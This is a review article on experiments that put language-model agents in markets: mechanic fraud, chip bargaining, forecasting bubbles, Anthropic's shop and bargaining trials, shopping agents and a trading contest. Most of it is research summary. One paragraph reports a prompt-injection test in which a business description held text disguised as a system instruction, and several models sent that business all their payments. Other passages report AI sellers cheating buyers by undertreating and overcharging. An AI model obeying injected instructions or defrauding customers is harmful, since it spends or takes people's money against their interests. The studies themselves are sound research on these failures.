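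In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (March 2026), Erlei and Meub repeated the version with four competing sellers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for every buyer and seller. They first ran one-period markets, 50 for each set of rules and each objective they gave the sellers.

Without any remedy, most of these markets broke down. Sellers with no stated objective charged an average of 5 for the small repair and 8 for the big one, and planned to do the small repair and charge for the big one every time. Buyers would have lost 3 on average by buying from them, so they were right to stay out. When sellers were liable, every buyer bought.

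The markets with verifiability show most clearly how the buyers decided. Sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, as in the first row of the table above. All the buyers bought, although their average gain of 1 was less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, which gave them the same mark-up on both repairs. Nobody bought, although an honest seller at those prices would have left buyers with an average gain of 3. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at how high prices were and overlooked the incentives that the mark-ups gave sellers. Overlooking them did the buyers no harm in the second case, because those sellers planned to do only small repairs, despite having no financial reason to.

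### Sixteen periods of trade

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 periods for each combination of rules and objectives, leaving out liability. Prices fell over the first few periods, and most buyers began to trade. The table compares people with AI agents in markets without verifiability or reputation. The AI columns differ only in the objective given to the sellers.

| | People | AI, no objective | AI, own payoff | AI, fairness | AI, total payoff |
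|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 3.95 | 4.37 | 3.43 |
| Big problems undertreated | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% | 7% |
| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Erlei and Meub describe participation as substantially higher among AI buyers than among people, but the difference was small unless the sellers had a social objective, and in one column fewer AI buyers than people traded. The gap was wider with verifiability, where 98% of AI buyers bought from sellers with no stated objective, compared with 88% of people.

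Trade was far more concentrated among the AI agents than among human traders. In a typical period, one seller served three or four of the four buyers. This may be because the buyers were all copies of GPT-5.1, which are likely to choose the same seller when they see the same prices. Nobody has tested whether buyers running on different models would buy from a wider range of sellers.

Fraud rates among AI sellers were close to either 0% or 100%, while the rate among people fell in between. The human rate is an average over sellers who always cheated, sellers who never did and sellers who sometimes did. Copies of one model with the same instructions have fewer sources of variation.

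The AI buyers did little to punish fraud. When they could recognise sellers who had been told to maximise their own payoff, they earned 0.87 a period, about half of what they would have received by staying out. They kept buying once prices were low enough. Human buyers in the same kind of market earned only slightly more, 0.94, so this weakness is not unique to AI.

Looking mainly at prices also worked quite well when repairs were verifiable. AI buyers then paid about 2.7. At that price, a buyer gains 2.3 on average even if the seller never does a big repair, so a buyer who expects to be cheated can reasonably accept it.

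### Did the remedies really fail?

Erlei and Meub report that verifiability and reputation helped people fairly consistently but had mixed effects on AI agents, sometimes lowering efficiency. Some of these comparisons are doubtful. When repairs were verifiable and no objective was stated, nearly all AI buyers traded and nearly all big problems went unsolved, whether or not buyers could recognise sellers. Efficiency should therefore have been about 32% in both cases, but the reported figures are 9% without reputation and 50% with it.

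Judging from the reported incomes, only about 40% of the buyers had small problems in the first case, compared with 58% in the second, although the design called for half. This difference explains most of the gap, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of reputation.

The comparison of efficiency with people is also flawed, because human sellers received 1.6 when they did not trade, which raises the baseline for their efficiency score. In the markets in the table above, efficiency was 13% for people and 47% for AI agents with no stated objective, but the average combined income of a buyer and a seller was almost the same, at 3.57 for people and 3.65 for AI agents.

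### Telling sellers to care about buyers

Sellers got the fairness or total-payoff objective from one sentence in the prompt, which told them either to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer or to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Either sentence nearly eliminated undertreatment, and the effect was too large for the mix of problems to explain.

This reduced the sellers' earnings. In the markets in the table, sellers with the fairness objective roughly broke even, while those maximising total payoff lost 0.82 a period. Their buyers earned 5.55 and 6.23 respectively. Few firms would keep an agent that loses money. However, verifiability made it easier for sellers to be honest and still profit. In markets with verifiability but no reputation, sellers with the fairness objective earned 0.85 a period, more than the 0.69 earned by sellers with no stated objective.

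A social objective also does not prevent every kind of cheating. Overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total, so a seller that maximises total payoff has no reason to avoid it. An earlier paper, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one-period markets and found that, under liability, sellers with the total-payoff objective overcharged 92% of the time.

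### People buying from AI sellers

In Erlei's experiments with markets of only AI agents, no buyer traded when there was no liability, even when repairs were verifiable and regardless of the sellers' objective. Every buyer traded when there was liability.

People recruited online did much better in the same one-period market. Without any remedy, 66% of buyers chose a seller, and only 15% to 20% of sellers planned to overcharge. These sellers were far more honest than the students in the 2011 study, which shows that the human benchmark depends heavily on who takes part and how the experiment is run.

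Erlei then let people buy from Claude sellers told to maximise their own payoff. Without a remedy, 44% to 50% of buyers chose one of these sellers, which always undertreated buyers with big problems. The market produced about 38% of the largest possible income, compared with 61% when the sellers were also people. The AI sellers earned more than human sellers had, and their buyers earned less. Under liability, people bought from AI sellers as often as from human ones.

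In one version, Erlei put the results of 300 human buyers' decisions into the prompt. When repairs were verifiable, Claude then raised its price for the big repair from 7 to 8 and kept the small one at 4, making the mark-ups equal. This attracted 67% of buyers, as many as human sellers did. People trust equal mark-ups, and sellers who set them were usually honest, but Claude still did only small repairs. Buyers gained 1 on average, instead of the 4 they could expect from an honest seller.

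### Letting people choose the agent's objective

In the last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude, and a large majority did so under every set of rules. The share rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when sellers could also choose the agent's objective. The most popular choices were the seller's own payoff and total payoff, and about a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness. A small majority chose an objective that took the buyer into account.

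Whether this helped buyers depended on whether they could see the objective. The figures below are for markets where sellers could choose and there was no liability or verifiability.

| | Objective hidden | Objective shown |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who chose an own-payoff agent | 53% | 11% |
| Buyers who chose a total-payoff agent | 20% | 58% |
| Income as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

When objectives were hidden, the agents that pursued their own payoff won customers by charging 3 and 5, while the agents with social objectives charged 4 and 8. When objectives were shown, the agents with social objectives won the customers instead, and the market produced more income than the one with only people. It still produced less than markets with liability, which reached 83% to 94% of the maximum.

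The sellers did not know that buyers might see the objective. If they had, more of them might have chosen a social objective to look trustworthy. The information buyers received was also always true. Erlei notes that without regulation, buyers would probably dismiss a seller's description of its own agent, since any seller could claim to have an honest one. Sellers had a reason to hide the truth, because they earned the most, 1.9 each, when every agent maximised the seller's payoff and buyers were not told. They earned 1.5 when they chose the objective and buyers could see it.

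### Bargaining over coloured chips

Unlike in a credence goods market, where one side knows more than the other, in most bargaining each side has private knowledge of what a deal is worth to it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, compared people and AI agents in a game of this kind. Players were in groups of three, and each got ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for chips of each other colour.

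Three players take turns, for nine turns in all, offering some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, the program picks one at random to make the trade. For example, if a green chip is worth $0.50 to both the proposer and another player, but a red chip is worth $0.80 to the proposer and $0.30 to the other player, then trading four of the proposer's green chips for five red ones gains the proposer $2.00 and the other player $0.50. A greedier offer would earn the proposer more if accepted, but it is more likely to fail.

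The 216 human players kept what they gained. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the same games with the same chips and values, each in groups of its own copies. Bayesian agents did the same. These programs, written for this game, estimate the other players' values, make the offer with the highest expected gain and revise their estimates after each response. The table gives averages for the three-colour game. The first row compares the three players' combined gains with the largest total possible without making anyone worse off.

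| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Proposer's gain, accepted offers | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |
| Proposer's gain if accepted, rejected offers | $1.83 | $0.35 | $0.53 | $3.39 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, accepted offers | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, rejected offers | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.78 |

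GPT-4o and people achieved similar totals, with two and four colours as well. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people. GPT-4o typically offered many chips for few and kept little of the gain for itself, and the other agents usually accepted, whereas people asked for more and were refused more often. A generous offer need not reduce the total, because whatever the proposer gives up goes to the other player. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and also had many offers rejected, but their accepted trades were valuable enough to put them well ahead.

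Qian and colleagues suggest that language models make concessions because developers train them on cooperative conversations. Poor arithmetic could be another reason. Agents had instructions never to propose a trade that would lose them money, but many of their offers did. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted offers cost it an average of $0.31. Human players could see on their screen what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade. The program gave agents this figure when they received an offer, but they had to work it out themselves when they made one.

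Human players made many offers to swap equal numbers of chips, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a norm of fairness. But swapping equal numbers of chips isn't the same as sharing the gains equally, and players may have chosen one-for-one because it is an easy opening offer. When they described their strategies afterwards, about twice as many mentioned profit as mentioned collaboration. Two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, made one-for-one offers about 90% of the time and gained less than people did.

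In this experiment, people, language models and Bayesian agents each played only against their own kind. A GPT-4o agent that gives too much away on its own turn can get it back when other copies of GPT-4o make offers, but it might not get it back from people who ask for more than they give.

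## Why do AI agents differ from people, and how far can the tests be trusted?

The overgenerous offers in the chip-trading game could come from training on cooperative conversations or from poor arithmetic, and the experiment could not separate the two. The cause is similarly unclear in most of the other markets. Researchers have proposed that models imitate the human text they learned from, that their behaviour depends on how well they reason, and that copies of one model are too alike. All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

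### Imitation of human text

Ouyang and Sui suggest that language models pick up human habits of thought from their training text, which includes market histories and accounts of how investors felt and reacted. If this is the main cause, agents should make the same mistakes as people, in the same direction. Models that learned from similar text should also behave similarly.

Agents share some human habits, such as expecting price rises to continue. But in second-price auctions, people bid above their values, while most models that get the bid wrong bid too low. Models also differ from one another. In Ouyang and Sui's market, some of the 14 models priced the share almost perfectly and others produced large bubbles.

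A looser version of the idea is harder to test. The training text also includes finance textbooks, so it covers both investors who chase prices and the reasons they shouldn't. A model that imitates this text could produce either a bubble or a price of exactly 14.

Ouyang and Sui's arguments that their agents do more than copy are not strong. They note that patterns such as heavier trading when forecasts differ arise from many agents interacting and appear in no single agent's text, that agents respond to instructions in the expected direction, and that bubbles vary widely between models. But Gode and Sunder's random traders showed that a market can produce orderly results whatever its traders are thinking, and a model that only copied would also write like a trend-chaser when told to be one.

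Ouyang and Sui accept that they cannot tell whether a bubble comes from a real bias or a copied one, and add that its consequences are the same either way. That is true once a bubble has formed, but the cause matters for predicting whether one will form, because a habit copied from stories about share prices might not appear in a market that few people have written about.

### Reasoning ability

Saxena and colleagues found bubbles mainly among models of middling ability that also made bold forecasts. In their test of boldness, the last three prices were 60.47, 63.49 and 67.47, and the model had to forecast two periods ahead. Repeating the last rise of 3.98 twice gives about 75.4. The rises were also growing, from 3.02 to 3.98, and a model that continues that growth forecasts about 78.3. A bubble requires this second kind of forecast, which pushes the price up faster and faster when all six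 agents make it.

Qwen3-14B allows a cleaner test because researchers can switch off the reasoning it writes before answering without otherwise changing the model. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. Since nothing else differed, the reasoning caused the bubbles. But 90% of the agents still made biased forecasts with reasoning off, so turning it off did not make them rational.

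Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off but changed the prompt to tell agents to think step by step, extrapolate trends and consider quadratic or exponential curves. Bubbles formed in 52% of 40 markets. This suggests that reasoning leads to bubbles by letting the model fit a curve to the prices. But some of the effect may simply come from agents following the instruction to extrapolate trends.

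The agents' explanations also support this. In markets with bubbles, more explanations used curves or growth rates and fewer mentioned the fundamental value. GPT-4.1 was an exception. It often used such methods but moderated its forecasts as the price rose, and its markets never formed a bubble.

The theory is that bubbles appear as a model's ability grows and disappear as it grows further. Switching reasoning on or off in one fairly small model tested only the first half, so it cannot establish the whole theory. Saxena and colleagues did not turn off the reasoning of a stronger model, such as Gemini-3-Flash, to see whether bubbles would start. The evidence for the second half comes from comparing models that also differ in size, maker and training.

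In other markets, more capable models seem to behave more as theory predicts when the prompt contains everything they need. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value, and a forecaster can calculate the theoretical price of 60 from the dividend and the interest rate. There is no such pattern when the best choice depends on what others do. Reasoning models acting as sellers kept prices high, and GPT-5.4 completed fewer trades than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

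### Copies that behave alike

One might expect six copies of one model to vary less than six people. Saxena and colleagues measured this variation by splitting forecast errors into a shared part and a part that comes from disagreement. Suppose the price is 100 and two agents forecast 110 and 130. Their average forecast of 120 is 20 too high, and each forecast is 10 away from that average. Squaring these gives a shared error of 400 and a disagreement of 100, which add up to the agents' average squared error of 500.

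For four of the five models that formed bubbles, the error that copies shared was larger than the error from their disagreement. But the copies still disagreed a good deal, and the split between the two kinds of error was similar in the human groups. Among models that formed no bubbles, the total error was much smaller, and disagreement usually made up most of it. So copies of one model do not always vary less than people do.

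Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had each of two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This suggests that copies of a model can come to differ because small random differences early in their reasoning carry through to their conclusions. The cases were about kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles and the results of social science experiments, so the share may be different in markets.

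Copies of an AI model choose more similar strategies than people do. In a credence goods market, either nearly all the AI mechanics cheated or nearly none did, while human sellers were a mixture. The design of the experiments partly explains this. Shah and colleagues point out that human bidders differ in preferences, experience and thinking even with identical instructions, and that their own agents had no personal descriptions, which might have made them vary too.

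Similarity among agents can explain why a group of them varies less than a group of people, but not why GPT-4o bids too low in an auction where people bid too high. If the agents' bids varied more around the same average, they would still be too low on average.

### Models that have read about the experiment

A model's training text may also have described the experiment, a problem researchers call data leakage. To check for it, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' explanations for telling words, such as the names of the original researchers. They also gave each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from and what its main result was. They then revealed that bubbles had formed and asked how high the price went. They asked each question five times.

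| Model | Telling words | Named the experiment | Knew the main result | Forecasts among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bubbles |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always 60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | Yes | At or near 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Biased, no bubbles |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | No | No | Yes | At or near 60 |
| Ten others | No | No | No | Four formed bubbles, six were biased without bubbles |

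Most of the frontier or near-frontier models showed signs of leakage, but the smaller ones did not. No model correctly stated how high the bubbles went, and their answers were mostly between 100 and 300 when the true figure was close to 1,000. Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage does not drive the models' main behaviour, since no model reproduced the human results exactly.

The table gives some reason for caution, because all three models that forecast 60 or close to it had also learned the experiment's main result in training. High ability and leakage went together, so comparing models can't fully separate their effects. Leakage is still unlikely to explain the forecasts of 60, because the result these models had learned was that people produce bubbles, and o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognised the experiment but forecast quite differently.

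The test can also miss leakage, because a model that fails to name a paper may still have absorbed its findings about how such markets behave. And using a word like "laboratory" does not always mean that a model is copying. The word appeared 311 times in o3's 1,800 explanations, but o3 used it when working out how to earn more, not when trying to act like a human subject.

Leakage matters most when agents are used in place of people, and it makes o3's bubbles poor evidence of what people would do. Qwen3-14B, which came closest to the human results overall, showed no sign of leakage, so it is a more credible substitute.

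Leakage matters less to someone who studies agents as market participants, because a firm that deploys an agent also deploys everything the agent has read, much as it would hire a trader for her experience. Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini-3-Flash as using its knowledge of how the market worked to forecast better, without assuming that the original bubbles would recur. Leakage is still a problem, though, because an agent that does well by recognising a famous experiment may do worse in a market that no paper describes.

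### New versions, different results

Results can become outdated quickly. In Ouyang and Sui's single-model markets, the average squared gap between the price and 14 was 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size. Among Google's models, it was 49.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The newer Llama may not be a better trader, since its copies probably hardly traded with each other. But mispricing also differed greatly between the two versions in mixed-model markets, at 99.8 and 8.3. Tests of the older version would have been very little help in predicting how the newer one behaves.

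Hardly any of the market experiments test the strongest models of late 2026. Many use models from 2024 or 2025, and even the newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, are no longer among the strongest. Smolin and Wilder include GPT-5.6 Terra, a more recent OpenAI model, but they study one-off decisions rather than markets.

Some findings should last longer than others because they follow from the price formula. For example, a forecaster among five trend-followers earns nothing by continuing to predict 60, whichever model makes the forecast. But the number of agents that follow the trend depends on the model, so a new version can change it.

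### Whether stated reasons and beliefs explain behaviour

Much of the evidence about why agents act as they do comes from text they write. To check whether this text matches what agents do, Ouyang and Sui counted words related to buying and selling in the agents' plans. Agents whose plans contained more buying words than selling words were about 20 percentage points more likely to be net buyers in the next period than agents whose plans had a balance of the two.

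Ouyang and Sui call the text a causal driver of trading, but their figures show only that the two are correlated. The same correlation would appear if a rising price led the agent both to write about buying and to buy. The link from plans to forecasts was weaker, and plans no longer clearly predicted the next period's forecast once they allowed for differences between rounds and between markets. Fish and colleagues provide better evidence of causation, because in their pricing experiment the agents' prices changed when the researchers replaced the agents' notes.

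A forecast or a probability is easier to check than a reason. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition, and asked for a diagnosis in a separate conversation, so the model could not make its diagnosis fit the probability it had stated.

Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of illness but diagnoses only the first group as ill. If more people in the first group turn out to be ill, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found some of this extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, and by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

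The strongest models' stated probabilities were therefore incomplete but useful. Yamin and colleagues add that passing their tests would not prove that a model believes what it reports, since a model capable of deliberate deception could pass too.

Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions, and tested whether a single belief could account for all the answers. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent.

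They also worded the same choice in different ways. Acting when the chance of an event is above 33% is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the choice was worded as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Buying a share is much like placing a bet, so if the difference carries over to markets, a weak model's price forecast could be a poor guide to its orders.

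Markets may be harder than these tasks because other participants react. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) examined models' internal beliefs about their opponents instead of asking the models to state them. When the researchers altered these beliefs, the models' play in repeated games moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials. They concluded that beliefs affect actions, but only weakly. An agent may therefore predict its rival's actions well and still fail to use that prediction.

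### Making models act more like people

Researchers can try to make models better stand-ins for people by training them further on records of human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, using over 10 million trials from about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, *Not Even Wrong*, 2025). *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than models built for particular tasks did, and that it also worked on new tasks.

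Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, so its success does not explain how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can judge Centaur's performance without looking closely at its training data. The second objection matters more for markets because Centaur learned from typical psychology tasks, whereas in a market each choice changes the prices everyone sees next. It would be useful to test Centaur in Ouyang and Sui's market, where the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest bubbles of any model.

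Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, left the model unchanged and searched for better prompts. A prompt can fit the human data by accident. If people who divide $20 with a stranger offer between $6 and $9, an agent told to offer a random amount in that range will match them. But it can't follow that instruction when there is only $5 to divide. An agent told that it is self-interested but fair could match people in both cases.

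Manning and Horton therefore took their prompts from theory, using one game to choose among them and other games to test them. In the first game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects a request of 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The prompts described agents who think different numbers of steps ahead, and Manning and Horton chose the mixture of GPT-4o agents that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices.

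In four new games, this mixture reduced the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes fitted one version of the original game but failed on others.

To rule out most leakage, Manning and Horton then designed 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of them. On average, the chosen agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the ordinary agents did and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, so the ordinary agents seem to have predicted people less well than the Nash equilibrium did.

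So tuning can make agents reproduce human patterns, at least those people show on their first attempt at a simple game. These games did not test whether agents learn as people do over many rounds, or whether a group of agents would produce a human-like market. Saxena and colleagues suggest applying the same method to their forecasting market, where a mixture of prompts might also add some of the variety that copies lack.

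### Limits of the human results

The human results also have weaknesses. Many participants were students, and other people sometimes behave differently. Credence goods sellers recruited online were more honest than students, but construction managers suffered from the winner's curse just as students did.

Participants in the experiments often had little money at stake. Saxena and colleagues report that in the pension funds' market, 1,300 points were worth one Dutch guilder, or about 45 euro cents. Perfect forecasts for 50 periods would have earned about €23, and a forecast that missed the price by 1 lost about one cent. People managing their own savings might take more care.

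The small number of markets is a more serious problem. The pension funds' experiment had 36 forecasters, but the six people in each market reacted to the same prices, so it provides only six independent observations of whether a bubble forms. Bubbles formed in five of the six markets, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The bubble rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish people from Qwen3-32B, which formed bubbles in 40% of its markets, or from Qwen3-14B, which formed them in all of its markets.

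Even the size of people's errors in auctions is partly a guess. When Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids, they set the range of low bids by convention because the original papers did not report it. They also found that two sets of figures in Kagel and Levin's 1993 paper could not both fit their model of bidding.

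## Do the laboratory patterns appear when AI agents trade for real?

Trials in which agents deal with real customers, goods or money can show whether the patterns from the experiments recur, but mistakes are harder to identify in these trials.

### How far AI agents already price, buy and trade

Several companies are preparing for AI shoppers. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, according to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment system for AI agents, according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025).

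harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* reports that the brokerage platform Robinhood now lets investors trade through AI agents. Large firms are more cautious. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes hedge funds and banks that use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but keep a person involved when real money is traded.

Many firms adopted AI pricing before language models could set prices. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted job advertisements that mention pricing and ask for AI skills. The share of pricing jobs that ask for these skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that advertised such jobs also saw faster growth in sales, employment and mark-ups. But larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, so the link does not show that AI raised their mark-ups. It is also weak evidence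 about LLM agents, since most of the period came before them.

Few of the trials below gave people the same task as the agents, and companies that sell AI models or trading tools ran several of them as demonstrations. The trials are better evidence of what agents do than of whether people would do the same.

### A shop that gave in to its customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop for office staff. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in a chat channel. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind.

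The agent also failed to learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days.

These losses resemble the overgenerous offers that GPT-4o made when trading chips. Anthropic suspects, as Qian and colleagues did, that the cause is developers training models to be helpful. But the agent also quoted prices without checking what items cost, so ignorance rather than generosity may explain some of its losses.

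The second phase, in 2025, helps separate the two. Anthropic switched to newer Claude models, showed the agent the cost of everything in stock, and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Customers could still talk the agent into bad ideas, so better information did not remove its tendency to please customers. Anthropic changed several things at once, and staff had grown tired of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

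Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second agent that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A copy of the same model is a weak check on an agent because it is likely to miss the same things.

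Anthropic judged that the first version performed worse than a human manager would have. That seems likely, but no human manager ran the shop for comparison.

### Agents that bargained for their owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents, each with a budget of $100, posted offers and haggled without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

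Anthropic ran this market in four parallel versions. Deals counted in only one, where every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In two others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20.

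The chip-trading agents had faced only copies of themselves, but in these mixed markets the weaker agent's owner paid for its concessions.

The owners did not seem to notice. They gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 the results from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

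Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, a few sentences in the prompt changed prices substantially. But with only 69 participants, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A laboratory agent is told exactly what a unit is worth to it, but a real shopper's agent has to infer what an item is worth to its owner from a short conversation. Project Deal had no comparison group of employees bargaining for themselves, so we can't tell whether they would have found more deals or better prices than their agents did.

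### What makes a shopping agent choose a product

Allouah and colleagues tested how agents choose among eight products on a mock shopping page. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random to measure the effect of each. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after one change if it had chosen that product 10% of the time before. The first and last rows are calculated from the paper's estimates.

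| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The agents respond to price about as strongly as human shoppers did in earlier research, and like them favour products that are near the top of a page or endorsed by the platform. But the models differ so much from one another that most of them must differ from people in the size of these effects. Within a row, for example, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two.

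A product is no better for being in the top row, so the agents' preference for that row is a mistake by any textbook standard. The agents still favoured certain positions when Allouah and colleagues told them to ignore position, and when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of data. People may look at the top of a page first because scrolling and reading take effort, but the agents saw all eight products at once.

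Other tests had one right answer. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o chose a lower-rated one 72% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Newer models generally made fewer such mistakes. An update can also change behaviour unrelated to skill. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release favoured those in the top row.

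### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a larger simulated market with agents on both sides. In one version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal or a repair service among 300 businesses. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met all of the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer whose agent bought them for $18 from a suitable business gained $22. If the business lacked the parking that the customer needed, the customer lost $18.

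GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when the program gave them the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they got more search results. Customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of results rose from three to 100. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

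One reason may be that agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues write that this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in at least one of their own results the advantage was only 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

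They call this satisficing, which means taking the first offer that is good enough, like the house seller described earlier. An agent can compare three offers with little effort, so it has less reason than a person to stop at the first. But taking the first offer does harm only if a later one would have been better. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If the businesses were identical here too, the agents lost nothing by not waiting, and the fall in gains with more search results is better evidence of harm.

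AI agents share only some of their weaknesses with people. When Bansal and colleagues let one business invent awards and customer numbers in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models sent it more payments. Such claims are meant to fool people too. Another description contained text disguised as a system instruction to choose that business, and the same three models often sent it all their payments. A human reader would probably have found the text odd and ignored it. Both tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

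### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded contracts that let them bet on a price rise or fall with up to 20 times their own money. At 20 times, a 5% move against the bet wipes out the stake.

Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%. The six models lost 28% on average.

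In a later round, eight models traded contracts linked to US technology shares for two weeks under four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their money overall. A further season with Nof1's own model had not begun by late November 2026.

The contest is too short and too noisy to rank the models. How often Qwen traded also changed greatly between rounds. It won the first round with only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238. In the later round, Qwen made 1,418 trades under one set of rules, compared with 158 for Grok 4.20, which had the best result. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that some differences between models were consistent across its early trials (for example, Claude rarely bet on falling prices), but these trials all used much the same market and set-up.

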